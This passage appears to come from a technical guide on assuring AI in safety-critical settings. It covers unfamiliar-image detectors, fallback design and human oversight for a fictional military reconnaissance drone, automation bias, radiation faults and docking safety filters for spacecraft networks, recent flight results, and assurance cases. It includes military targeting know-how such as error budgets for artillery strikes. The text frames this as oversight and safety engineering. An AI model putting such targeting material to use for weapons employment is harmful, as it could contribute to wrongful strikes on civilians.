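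More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar images still have high error rates on difficult cases. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. All 655 had been in ImageNet under wrong labels, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. When they set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, every combination of network and detector they tried also accepted at least 51 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. These photographs are unusually hard, since they had already fooled human labellers, and the best network's detectors did 3.8 times better on another recent collection. But an enemy who disguises an armoured vehicle as a farm lorry is trying to create the same kind of difficult image.

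Averages can hide such failures. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that the best detector in one test on a task about almonds accepted 93.4 per cent of pictures of rye flakes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that, across 17 kinds of image, the detector with the best average had a worst case of 96 per cent. The drone's team therefore has to test a detector on aerial pictures of vehicles, whatever its published scores.

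Suppose the team chooses a detector that flags 5 per cent of familiar frames and 49 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and that one frame in 100 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 frames it would flag 49 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 9 per cent of its warnings would be correct. At five frames a second, the operator would get a warning about every four seconds and would soon ignore them.

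A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that teams should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard, and show that ranking them by how well they spot unfamiliar data can favour the wrong monitor. Errors on normal-looking images are more dangerous. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look normal and produce a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features it needs, and proposes monitoring the network's internal representation of the scene.

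Adding a second sensor is often more useful than adding a second analysis of the same image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes monitors that compare a network's output with data from a laser scanner or another camera, and finds them powerful for tasks involving the position and shape of objects. A thermal camera on the drone could detect a warm engine in a patch of orchard where the recogniser drew no box. It would not help with a truck whose engine had cooled after being parked all day, and heavy netting might hide the heat of a warm engine.

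For the drone, the team should start with the light meter, visibility sensor, map and rangefinder, because the rules that use them are simple enough to verify. A thermal camera would be a sensible next purchase. A learned detector of unfamiliar pictures is better used to choose frames for engineers to examine after the flight, at least until the team has measured what share of the recogniser's real errors it catches.

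### Failing safe or carrying on

Once a monitor finds a problem, the system can either fail safe, by moving to a harmless state, or keep working with fewer functions, which engineers call fail-operational design. Aircraft often have to keep working because they cannot stop in mid-air.

The drone needs a different answer for each function.

| Problem | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke hides the ground | Stop drawing boxes but keep sending video | The operator may still see something useful |
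| The rangefinder fails | Keep showing boxes, marked as unconfirmed, but withhold coordinates | A sighting can warn a patrol but should not guide artillery |
| The steering network fails | Fly a planned circuit | The camera can still search |
| The radio link fails | Fly home by a planned route and store the pictures | Nobody can check the boxes |
| Satellite navigation fails | Withdraw using other instruments, with boxes off | The drone cannot enforce the map boundary reliably |

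The screen has to show whichever response the team chooses. Otherwise an operator may mistake a recogniser that has shut down for one that is finding nothing, and send a patrol down an unmonitored road.

A system can keep operating after a fault only if it has backup components that do not fail in the same way. Comparing two independent recognisers can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is right. With three, the drone could take a majority vote, provided they were not copies of the same network. One recogniser combined with a thermal camera and a trained observer may protect the army better than three recognisers.

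The fallback's rating should reflect its job. If commanders have told patrols to rely on the drone's warnings, losing the video becomes a safety hazard, and a second drone may need to be ready. If patrols have other protection, bringing the drone home is enough. The UK Ministry of Defence also tells teams to consider failures that spread between connected systems. For example, if ten drones switch to manual search when smoke drifts across the front, one operator may have to watch ten videos at once.

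### The operator as a safeguard

The operator's performance needs as much evidence as the recogniser's. The earlier error budget for the fictional drone assumed that the operator and a second source would stop 99 of every 100 wrong alerts, which they could do if each independently caught 90 per cent. If the operator began to accept most boxes and caught only half the errors, five in 100 would get through instead of one, causing five times as many wrongful strikes.

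Two incidents in 2003 show how a human safeguard can fail. During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the first incident found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that would have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and had covered too little about spotting false alarms.

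The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while there were only nine ballistic-missile engagements. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire, so an extra approval button would have achieved little without better information and training.

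Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

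This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make operators worse at catching its errors. That is only an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public with no military training, and no lives were at stake.

A second study from 2024, by Colin Holbrook and three colleagues, used a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, classified one of them and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Like those in the first study, the participants were civilians, so the drone's team should not copy the figures into its error budget. But the result casts doubt on the popular remedy of making operators record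 their own judgement before they see the machine's, because participants in both studies had done that.

The team should measure the effect with its own operators. It could give them recorded flights that include known false boxes, at about the rate expected in service, and count how many of those boxes they reject with and without time pressure. Training should include the recogniser's typical mistakes, so that operators learn when to doubt it. The European Defence Agency calls this goal "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Whoever checks the second source should do so before learning where the recogniser drew its box.

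### What meaningful human control requires

The British directive is based on "meaningful human control", which it says people exercise through involvement that suits the context. It requires teams to analyse how they divide work between people and AI, so that humans remain in control of a system's effects and accountable for them. It does not set a minimum decision time or specify what an operator's screen must show. For the drone, the team can translate meaningful human control into conditions on time, information and authority.

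The operator's time is the easiest to check. If the drone passes 1,000 vehicles an hour and 20 are military, the operator gets about 39 alerts, or one every 92 seconds. That may be enough time to examine the picture and ask for a second source. If the army gives the same operator five drones to save staff, the interval falls to 18 seconds. The operator still approves every alert but can no longer check them properly. The contract or operating rules should therefore limit the number of alerts per operator, and the system should queue or drop the excess without treating a lack of response as approval.

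Warnings also have to arrive early enough to act on. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts future violations of safety limits so that test pilots have time to abort a manoeuvre.

The operator needs to see the recogniser's record in similar conditions and any active warning from a monitor, as well as the original picture and its age, which the specification already requires. A confidence score of 0.97 is not much help if identifications with scores that high are often wrong in smoke. The operator also needs the authority to reject an alert, stop the boxes or recall the drone without first persuading a superior. Commanders can undermine this authority, for instance by praising crews for speed and questioning only those who hold fire.

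The strongest objection to these measures is that they take too long. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, argued in December 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that he compared the few tenths of a second the best pilot needs to act with the microsecond an AI might need. He accepted that people could supervise, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

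Kendall is probably right about the fastest parts of air combat, where a person who has half a second to veto a manoeuvre has only nominal control. But the argument does not apply to every military decision. The drone's recogniser may save the operator several minutes of searching, and using one of them for a check still leaves a net saving. Before removing a check, a commander should have to show that the particular delay it causes would lose the engagement.

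Where intervention is impossible during operation, people have to exercise control before the machine acts. The European Defence Agency illustrates this with a fictional drone operator whose armed drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link. She has to choose the target and switch on the autonomous mode while she still has a connection. The drone cannot distinguish friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she first makes sure the drone is well away from her own troops. The link fails when the drone is still several hundred metres from the target, and after that nobody can abort the attack.

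The operator has real control over the attack only if conditions stay much as she judged them. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 12 seconds to cover its last 300 metres, and in that time a bus travelling at 15 metres a second could cover 180 metres. Her decision therefore has to allow for anything that could enter the area in those 12 seconds. The British directive lists restrictions on place, time and function as ways to limit a system's behaviour, and a designer could apply all three here. The drone could be allowed to attack only inside a small marked area, only within 15 seconds of losing the link, and only if its camera has kept the chosen vehicle in view throughout. If it cannot meet all three conditions, it should turn away to a place the operator has already confirmed is empty.

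Somebody must also be able to withdraw the whole system. The British directive requires staff to take an operational AI system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until the appropriate level of authority has reviewed it. For the surveillance drone, the operator on duty should be able to switch off the recogniser at once, but should not be able to return it to service alone.

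## Making AI dependable on spacecraft

A mechanic can repair a faulty drone after it lands, but engineers can almost never repair a spacecraft after launch. They have to protect it in advance against faults that may appear years later. Radiation adds to these faults, and spacecraft have little computing power, radio contact or test data to help engineers deal with them.

This section's example is a fictional 12-kilogram servicing satellite. It has to dock with a larger satellite, and a neural network controls its thrusters.

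Space missions have limited computing power and contact with Earth. InnoCube, a German research satellite that Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeLaR*, controls its orientation with a 40-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory. Each of its passes over a ground station lasts at most 12 minutes. A radio signal to Mars took about 20 minutes in December 2025, so operators on Earth could not steer a rover around a rock in real time.

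Flight data are scarce too. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that most of the evidence still came from simulation. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which engineers distrust autonomous systems because they have had too little testing, and this distrust limits further testing in space.

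### How a particle changes a network

A chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical state. A fast particle from the Sun or deep space can release enough charge as it passes through the chip to flip a bit. The chip usually survives, but the program keeps running with a wrong number.

The effect depends on which bit flips. Many compressed networks store each weight in eight bits. The first bit is worth −128 and the rest are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a weight of 37 is stored as 00100101. If a particle flips the last bit, the weight becomes 36, which hardly matters. If it flips the first, the weight becomes −91, and an input that should have raised the output now lowers it. A flip can do more damage in the usual uncompressed format, because some of the bits set the scale of the number. Flipping one of them can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

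A bit flip in an intermediate value affects only one calculation, so the servicing satellite might fire a thruster wrongly for one second and recover in the next. A flip in a stored weight affects every calculation until the software reloads that weight, so it could push the satellite the wrong way for a whole approach.

Many bit flips have no effect, because the network does not use that part of memory or the change is too small to alter the output. Others are severe. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single flip in the highest bits of the weights made a network's output almost random.

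*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test that exposed a small neural network on a reprogrammable chip to a neutron beam. Researchers counted 492 flipped bits, an average of one every 46 seconds. The network used only 10,240 of the memory's 262,144 bits, or 3.9 per cent, so a flip hit a bit it used only about three times an hour.

The beam was far more intense than the radiation in most orbits. To estimate the flip rate in orbit, engineers divide the 492 flips by the 1.18 × 10¹¹ particles that crossed each square centimetre. This gives the memory's effective target area, 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres, which they multiply by the particle rate in orbit. At an invented rate of 100 equally harmful particles per square centimetre per second, the memory would have a flip every 28 days, and the network would have a relevant flip about every two years. A recogniser like the drone's,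 with 40 million one-byte weights, has 31,250 times as many relevant bits, so in the same kind of memory it would have a relevant flip about every 33 minutes. The estimate is rough because neutrons only approximate the mix of particles in orbit, but it shows why small networks suit spacecraft.

One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes that 33 per cent of strikes do so, with an average of 2.65 flipped bits per strike. These figures are based on an earlier study's simulator, not on measurements in orbit.

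Instead of using a beam, engineers can use fault injection, in which a program flips chosen bits. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that a beam reproduces real conditions more accurately, but researchers can observe few signals inside the chip and so may not learn how an error spread. Fault injection can show how it spread. InnoCube's network file is 105 kilobytes, or about 840,000 bits, and one run takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's slow processor. At that speed, its engineers could flip every bit in turn and check the output for one input in about nine hours.

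### Protecting the weights and the calculation

Error-correcting memory is the usual first defence. It stores check bits with each group of data bits, typically eight for every 64, which let the hardware correct any single flip in the group and detect any two. A particle that flips several neighbouring bits could defeat this, so designers spread the bits of each group across the chip. They also have the computer regularly read the whole memory and correct single flips before a second occurs in the same group.

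Triple redundancy runs three copies of a calculation and takes the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability *p* = 0.001, the vote fails only when at least two copies do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

If three copies each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, a majority vote among them fails only about three times in a million. A voter that itself fails once in 100,000 uses would then be the main source of failure, so designers keep it very simple or triplicate it too. The copies also need separate memories. Running one program three times on the same computer catches a bit flip in an intermediate value but not a damaged weight, because all three runs read that weight from the same memory.

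Triple redundancy does not correct errors the network has learned. Suppose the servicing satellite's network mishandles one approach in 100 because its training never included a slowly tumbling target. Three copies of that network have the same weights and receive the same measurements, so they all make the same mistake and the vote does not catch it. The satellite still fails about once in 100 approaches, and the three-in-a-million figure applies only to random hardware faults.

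The extra copies also need memory and power. Three copies of InnoCube's file would take 315 kilobytes, more than its processor's working memory. If each weight takes four bytes, as is usual, rounding the weights to one byte each would shrink the three copies to about 79 kilobytes in total.

Selective hardening needs less redundancy than full triplication because it protects only the parts where a bit flip does most damage. With eight-bit weights, designers could triplicate just the two most significant bits, which takes 12 bits per weight instead of the 24 needed to triplicate all eight. A single flip in the unprotected bits can then change the weight by at most 32 steps out of 256. Fault-aware training, which can also be used, exposes the network to such faults while it learns so that it depends less on any one weight. It needs no extra hardware, but it may not help with kinds of fault that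 the training left out.

The servicing satellite could sensibly use a small eight-bit network stored in error-correcting memory, with software that reloads the weights from a protected copy before each approach. Triple redundancy makes more sense for the much smaller program that checks the network's commands.

### A safety filter for docking

An undamaged network can still give a dangerous command. A collision could destroy both satellites and, if someone was at fault, make the launching state liable. The servicing satellite therefore needs run-time assurance, which is well suited to docking because instruments can measure distance and speed, the two quantities that matter most.

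Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, used this limit:

‖*v*‖ ≤ 0.2 + 4*n*‖*r*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the speed relative to the target in metres a second, ‖*r*‖ is the distance in metres, and *n* is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians a second. The satellite may travel at up to 4.3 metres a second when it is a kilometre from the target, 0.61 at 100 metres and 0.24 at 10 metres. A second rule caps the speed along each axis at 10 metres a second.

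The limit depends on the orbit so that its slope is steep enough for the satellite to obey it while drifting around the target on certain closed ellipses that use no fuel. If something goes wrong, the satellite can wait safely on one of these ellipses.

Developers could try to train the network to stay within the limit instead. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) describes training that deducts points in proportion to the excess speed. But Lu and colleagues point out that such penalties encourage a network to stay within a limit but don't enforce it.

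A filter enforces the limit by correcting the command before it reaches the thrusters. Suppose the fictional satellite is 100 metres from the target and closing at 0.60 metres a second, and its network commands full thrust towards it. The figures below leave out orbital forces, which the real filter includes.

1. The filter calculates the margin, which is the speed limit minus the actual speed. Here it is 0.611 − 0.600 = 0.011 metres a second.
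2. It predicts the effect of the command. A thrust of 1 newton would add 0.083 metres a second every second, so the satellite would break the limit almost at once.
3. It works out how fast the margin may shrink. Designers allow less shrinkage as the margin gets smaller. With an invented setting of a tenth of the margin per second, the allowance is 0.0011.
4. It finds the command closest to the network's that stays within this allowance. The approach itself lowers the speed limit by 0.0025 metres a second every second, so the satellite has to slow by at least 0.0014, which takes 0.017 newtons of braking.

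The filter therefore replaces 1 newton forwards with 0.017 newtons backwards. If the network's output had been a stronger braking force, the filter would have left it unchanged.

Dunlap and colleagues compared this design with three other filters in simulated approaches from almost 10 kilometres away. A deliberately aggressive conventional controller broke the limits without a filter, but stayed within them with any of the four. The simplest filter switches to a backup command at the boundary. The closest-command filter described above took 3.25 times as much computing time, and two that predict a backup path took 11 and 13 times as much. The predictive version of the switching filter also switched rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. For a small satellite, the closest-command design is a good compromise if engineers can specify the safe region in advance.

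The guarantee depends on assumptions including a circular orbit, rigid satellites that the equations treat as points, and thrusters strong enough to brake in time. The thruster assumption needs checking because the printed condition omits the satellite's mass. With the mass of 12 kilograms included, a 1-newton thruster meets the condition only within about 2.9 kilometres of the target, not the 10 kilometres that the paper assumes. The separate speed cap probably makes up for this shortfall at greater distances, but a reviewer should ask for proof.

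In the 2024 training set-up, docking counts as successful if the satellite comes within 10 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. The 2021 speed limit would allow 0.24 metres a second at that distance. The 2024 version halves the slope of the limit and measures distance from the 10-metre mark, so the limit there is exactly 0.2. Neither version covers the contact itself, when the latches meet.

A filter that prevents collisions does not ensure that the satellite docks. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a related filter to keep a spacecraft out of a forbidden sphere around its target. The paper calls the filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a poor enough network can still miss the dock.

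The filter also reduces the harm from radiation. If a particle damages a weight and the network outputs a command for a dangerous burn, the filter corrects it as it would any other dangerous command. This works only if the filter's own program and the position data are sound, so they should get the strongest protection.

### Flights from 2025 and 2026

Networks have now made control or planning decisions on several missions, though what the engineers delegated differs greatly.

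| Flight | What the AI decided | Checks beforehand | What stayed conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, 13 February 2025 | A first guess at a path | Simulation and a low-friction table | A solver produced the final path and enforced the limits |
| Astrobee, 27 May 2025 | Force and torque | Two simulators and the table | Position estimates, fan control and a backup controller |
| InnoCube, October to December 2025 | Torque on three wheels | Simulation with measured sensor noise | Sensors, hard limits and automatic shutdown |
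| Perseverance, 8 and 10 December 2025 | Waypoints on a map | A virtual rover and human review | Steering around obstacles between waypoints |
| A small satellite, results published October 2026 | Pointing directions | Thousands of simulations and 18 hardware tests | The satellite's own attitude control |

Astrobees are cube-shaped robots, about 30 centimetres wide, that fly inside the International Space Station using fans. Researchers use them to test software in weightlessness, but the station's air, walls and crew make operating there much easier than outside.

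The February test had the safer design. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a network to generate an initial path, which a conventional solver then corrected until it met every limit. Across the test's 18 trajectories, starting from the network's path cut the solver's average time from 2.6 seconds to 1.1 for paths with rotation, and from 14.3 to 7.0 for paths around familiar virtual obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the average rose from 11.2 seconds to 12.7, because the network's path often went straight through them and the solver had to repair it. The network's mistakes therefore made planning slower but not less safe, as long as the robot could wait.

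In May, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a network control the robot's force and torque directly in an experiment called APIARY. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The first attempt to dock failed, possibly because the robot had misjudged its position. Its software detected that the error was too large and switched to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. A human operator ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the radio link dropped out. The network was less accurate than the ordinary controller, so the flight is better evidence for the backup than for replacing the ordinary controller with a network.

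InnoCube's network received 39 numbers every second and set the torque on three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning faster or slower. In two sets of tests in mid-December, it completed 13 manoeuvres, each time holding the satellite within one degree of its target orientation for at least 15 seconds. It did this even though the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, a fault the simulator had not included.

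The satellite's ordinary controller met the same standard in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres, but the comparison is unfair to it because the original mission never required accuracy better than 17 degrees and nobody had fine-tuned the controller in orbit. The angles came from gyroscopes alone, so they show how accurately the satellite turned from its starting position, not its actual orientation.

InnoCube carried a "Safety Cage", a design from the European handbook on machine learning in space. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or a wheel exceeded its limit, the cage would switch off the network and let the satellite drift. Drifting is safe for InnoCube because it can generate enough solar power even while tumbling. A satellite approaching a docking target could not drift safely, which is why the servicing satellite needs its fuel-free ellipse.

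Perseverance's drives involved a different kind of delegation because the AI ran on Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) confirms that a model that interprets images and text used orbital images and slope data to choose the waypoints for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

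Only the draft route was planned without input from human route planners, although NASA JPL describes the route itself that way. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Anthropic, which made the model, reports that engineers made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not received, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The same account includes the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, which is plausible, but two drives are too few to confirm it. The one-way delay was harmless here because the team had time to check the whole plan before the rover moved.

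The best-documented flight result published in 2026 comes from Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues. Their network sent a satellite pointing commands to keep a sensor facing its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight test, the team ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight with more of the real hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the commands were calculated and showed that the network was sending them too often for the satellite to settle.

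In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target as intended when the Sun approached. A statistical monitor that read the network's internal values began to predict the loss of pointing about 350 seconds before it happened. This result is promising, but the situation resembled the monitor's training data, so the flight did not test the monitor on anything unfamiliar. Results for the satellite's safety filter are due in a later paper.

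Other flights have followed. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reported a test in August, and SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported another in November. These trade-press reports are weaker evidence than a team's own flight data.

Some teams have also trained models in space. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes such experiments from August 2025. But ground tests cover only the model as it was before that training. Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to depend heavily on monitors and filters in that case, and they leave the verification of continuous learning to future work. Until continuous learning can be verified, a satellite that can collide with another should fly with frozen weights.

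### What a few successful flights can establish

These flights prove that a network trained in simulation can control a real spacecraft, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. InnoCube's 13 successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 21 per cent, and Perseverance's two drives only that it was below 78 per cent. One failure in eight on Astrobee is consistent with a true rate as high as 47 per cent. Even these limits hold only if the trials were independent, and several manoeuvres by one machine in one session are not.

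The tests were also too short to reveal much about the effects of radiation. InnoCube's experiments could last 15 minutes at most. If a harmful bit flip occurred once a month, a 15-minute test would have about a 1 in 2,900 chance of including it. Beam tests and fault injection provide much better evidence of these effects.

Lu and colleagues note that the reported performance of hybrid designs depends on the complete system, so the successes cannot be credited to the networks alone. Several papers may also describe one campaign, which makes the evidence easy to overcount. Lu and colleagues count such papers as a single demonstration, which is right for the Naval Research Laboratory's two papers on its Astrobee flight.

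A flight is more informative as a test of the simulator. If simulation and flight agree, engineers have better grounds to rely on thousands of simulated runs under similar conditions. InnoCube's final pointing accuracy in flight matched the simulation well, but in the repeated manoeuvres it took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. Engineers could reasonably use that simulator to predict pointing accuracy but not to schedule manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues also found a close match, usually within five degrees, although they reran the simulations after the flight with the true starting conditions.

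A few good flights can therefore justify giving a network slightly more authority, with the same safeguards. On the network's first flight, a conventional controller should fly the servicing satellite while the network only records the commands it would have given. The network could then control the satellite a kilometre from the target, later at 100 metres, and dock only after the results at each distance have matched the simulator. The team should also deliberately trigger the filter while the satellite is still far from the target. InnoCube's Safety Cage never had to act during its experiments, so those flights provide no evidence that it would have worked.

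## Building and judging the assurance case

The drone's team now has flight results, a red team's report, a proof about the range and map limits, and measurements of how its operators behave. The risk owner, who did none of this work, has to decide whether it justifies flying. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from that evidence to a claim about the system. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case if its claim is only about safety.

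Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems* (2021), a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, describes building an assurance case as collecting evidence, often from several parties, and arranging it as a logical argument. Test reports become part of that argument only when someone explains why the results support the claim.

### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for every AI system in the US Department of Defense: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risk, for its whole life. Each team must then state the claim's context, which consists of the system's scope, the intended outcomes and the risks the team would not accept.

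The top claim should not go beyond the evidence. The fictional drone's army wants to claim that artillery use causes at most one wrongful strike per 10,000 alerts. The specification allows 2 false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles. If 20 vehicles in every 1,000 are military and the recogniser finds 19 of them, about 9 per cent of its alerts are wrong. The operator and the second source stop 99 per cent of these wrong alerts, leaving one wrongful strike per 1,070 alerts, about nine times the limit. The claim would therefore be false even if the recogniser and its operators met every requirement. The team should narrow the claim and cover artillery use in a separate case with a stricter false-alarm limit or stronger checks.

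The top claim is supported by sub-claims, which together must be enough to establish it, and by an argument that explains why they are enough. Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or directly on evidence. The team also records its doubts. A doubt that would defeat a claim if true is called a defeater. The team must disprove each defeater, change the system or the claim, or pass the defeater to the risk owner as a known risk.

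Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much "credit" a case takes for the behaviour of its AI components. A case that the drone will stay away from a town takes none, because the guard works regardless of what the steering network does. A case about the accuracy of the boxes takes nearly all its credit from tests of the network, so an assessor should spend most of their time on those tests.

### Drawing the argument

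A missing step is easy to overlook in a long prose report. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, turns the argument into a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones, circles refer to evidence, rounded boxes give context, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has argued for yet. The 2021 edition of the standard also includes notation for challenges to a claim.

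An assessor can quickly see from such a diagram which goals lack evidence and where much of the case depends on a single item of evidence. But GSN does not test the reasoning. Someone can fill in every element correctly and still reach a false conclusion, and a tidy diagram may make a poor argument look better than it is.

### AMLAS

GSN provides a notation for assurance arguments but not their content. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) supplies content for machine learning, combining ready-made argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence they need. A team works through the method's six stages while it develops the model.

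| Stage | What the drone's team has to argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The recogniser's job and operating domain follow from the hazards of the whole drone |
| Requirements | The limits on misses and false alarms are strict enough for that job |
| Data | The pictures suit those limits and that domain |
| Model learning | The developers had good reasons for their choice of network and training method |
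| Verification | Independent checks show that the trained network meets its requirements |
| Deployment | The network still meets them inside the drone, with its real camera and processor |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence. The project is a useful example of a finished assurance case, but it establishes little about safety on real roads because the braking system ran in a simulator with a deliberately small operating domain.

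*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out two limits of AMLAS. AMLAS covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which suits the drone, and its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. Those requirements would not cover an operator who approves every box, so the AMLAS argument can form only one branch of the case for the whole drone.

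### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby launched with a manifesto in 2020, is stricter about the reasoning. It limits authors to five kinds of step. They may divide a claim into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, make a vague claim precise, calculate a result, or bring in evidence. Each step needs a "side-claim" to explain why it is valid. For example, if the team tested the network on a desktop computer and argues that the drone will behave the same way, the side-claim is that the two computers produce the same boxes. The team has to support that claim too.

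The method also separates measurements from the conclusions the team wants to draw. For example, operators might reject 198 of 200 false boxes in an exercise, and the team might want to conclude that tired operators will reject 99 in 100 during a battle. Merging the two statements hides the step from exercise to battle, which is the most doubtful part of the argument.

The aim is to search for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. A team facing an inventive enemy will seldom meet this standard, but aiming for it is still useful because it makes searching for doubts part of the team's job.

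Assessors can weigh an item of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the flight test, for example, the recogniser may miss at most two of 30 vehicles. A network with a miss rate of 5 per cent passes 81 per cent of the time, and one with a miss rate of 20 per cent passes about 4.4 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore about 18 times as likely from the better network. A record showing that the tests exercised every neuron would be equally likely for a good network and a bad one, so it does not support the claim.

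### A short case for the drone

Suppose version 4.2 of the fictional recogniser has passed its flight tests and the army wants to use it for reconnaissance. The top claim is that at least nine in ten of its alerts will be correct from April to October, over open farmland where about 20 in every 1,000 vehicles are military. A trained operator checks every alert, and nobody fires on the basis of an alert.

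| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. It flags at least 90 in 100 military vehicles | It found 2,304 of 2,400 on closed farmland between April and October, and missed no more than two of 30 in any combination of conditions | The enemy may use new netting. An intelligence officer reviews the list every week |
| B. It flags at most 2 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | It flagged none of 5,100 on 204 flights over working farms between 3 May and 28 June. After correction for vehicles on the same flight, these count as 1,500 independent ones | The labels may be wrong. A second team relabelled every vehicle |
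| C. It draws no boxes beyond 2,000 metres or over towns | A proof covers all permitted inputs | The rangefinder may fail. The drone then withholds coordinates and marks the boxes as unconfirmed |
| D. The drone carries the network that the team tested | The files match exactly, and both computers drew the same boxes on 10,000 frames | Someone may load another version. The drone refuses unsigned files |

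The argument is a calculation. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 20 are military. The recogniser flags at least 18 of these and at most two of the 980 civilian vehicles, so at least 18 in every 20 alerts are correct. Sub-claims C and D ensure that the test results apply to the boxes the operator sees.

One link is too weak to support the top claim, even though all the evidence in the table is genuine and the sums are right. A careful reader can find the weak link from the table alone.

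### How an assessor finds the weak link

The assessor compares the conditions in the top claim with those in which the team collected each piece of evidence. The months match for sub-claim A but not for sub-claim B, because the flights over working farms ended on 28 June and the claim runs until October.

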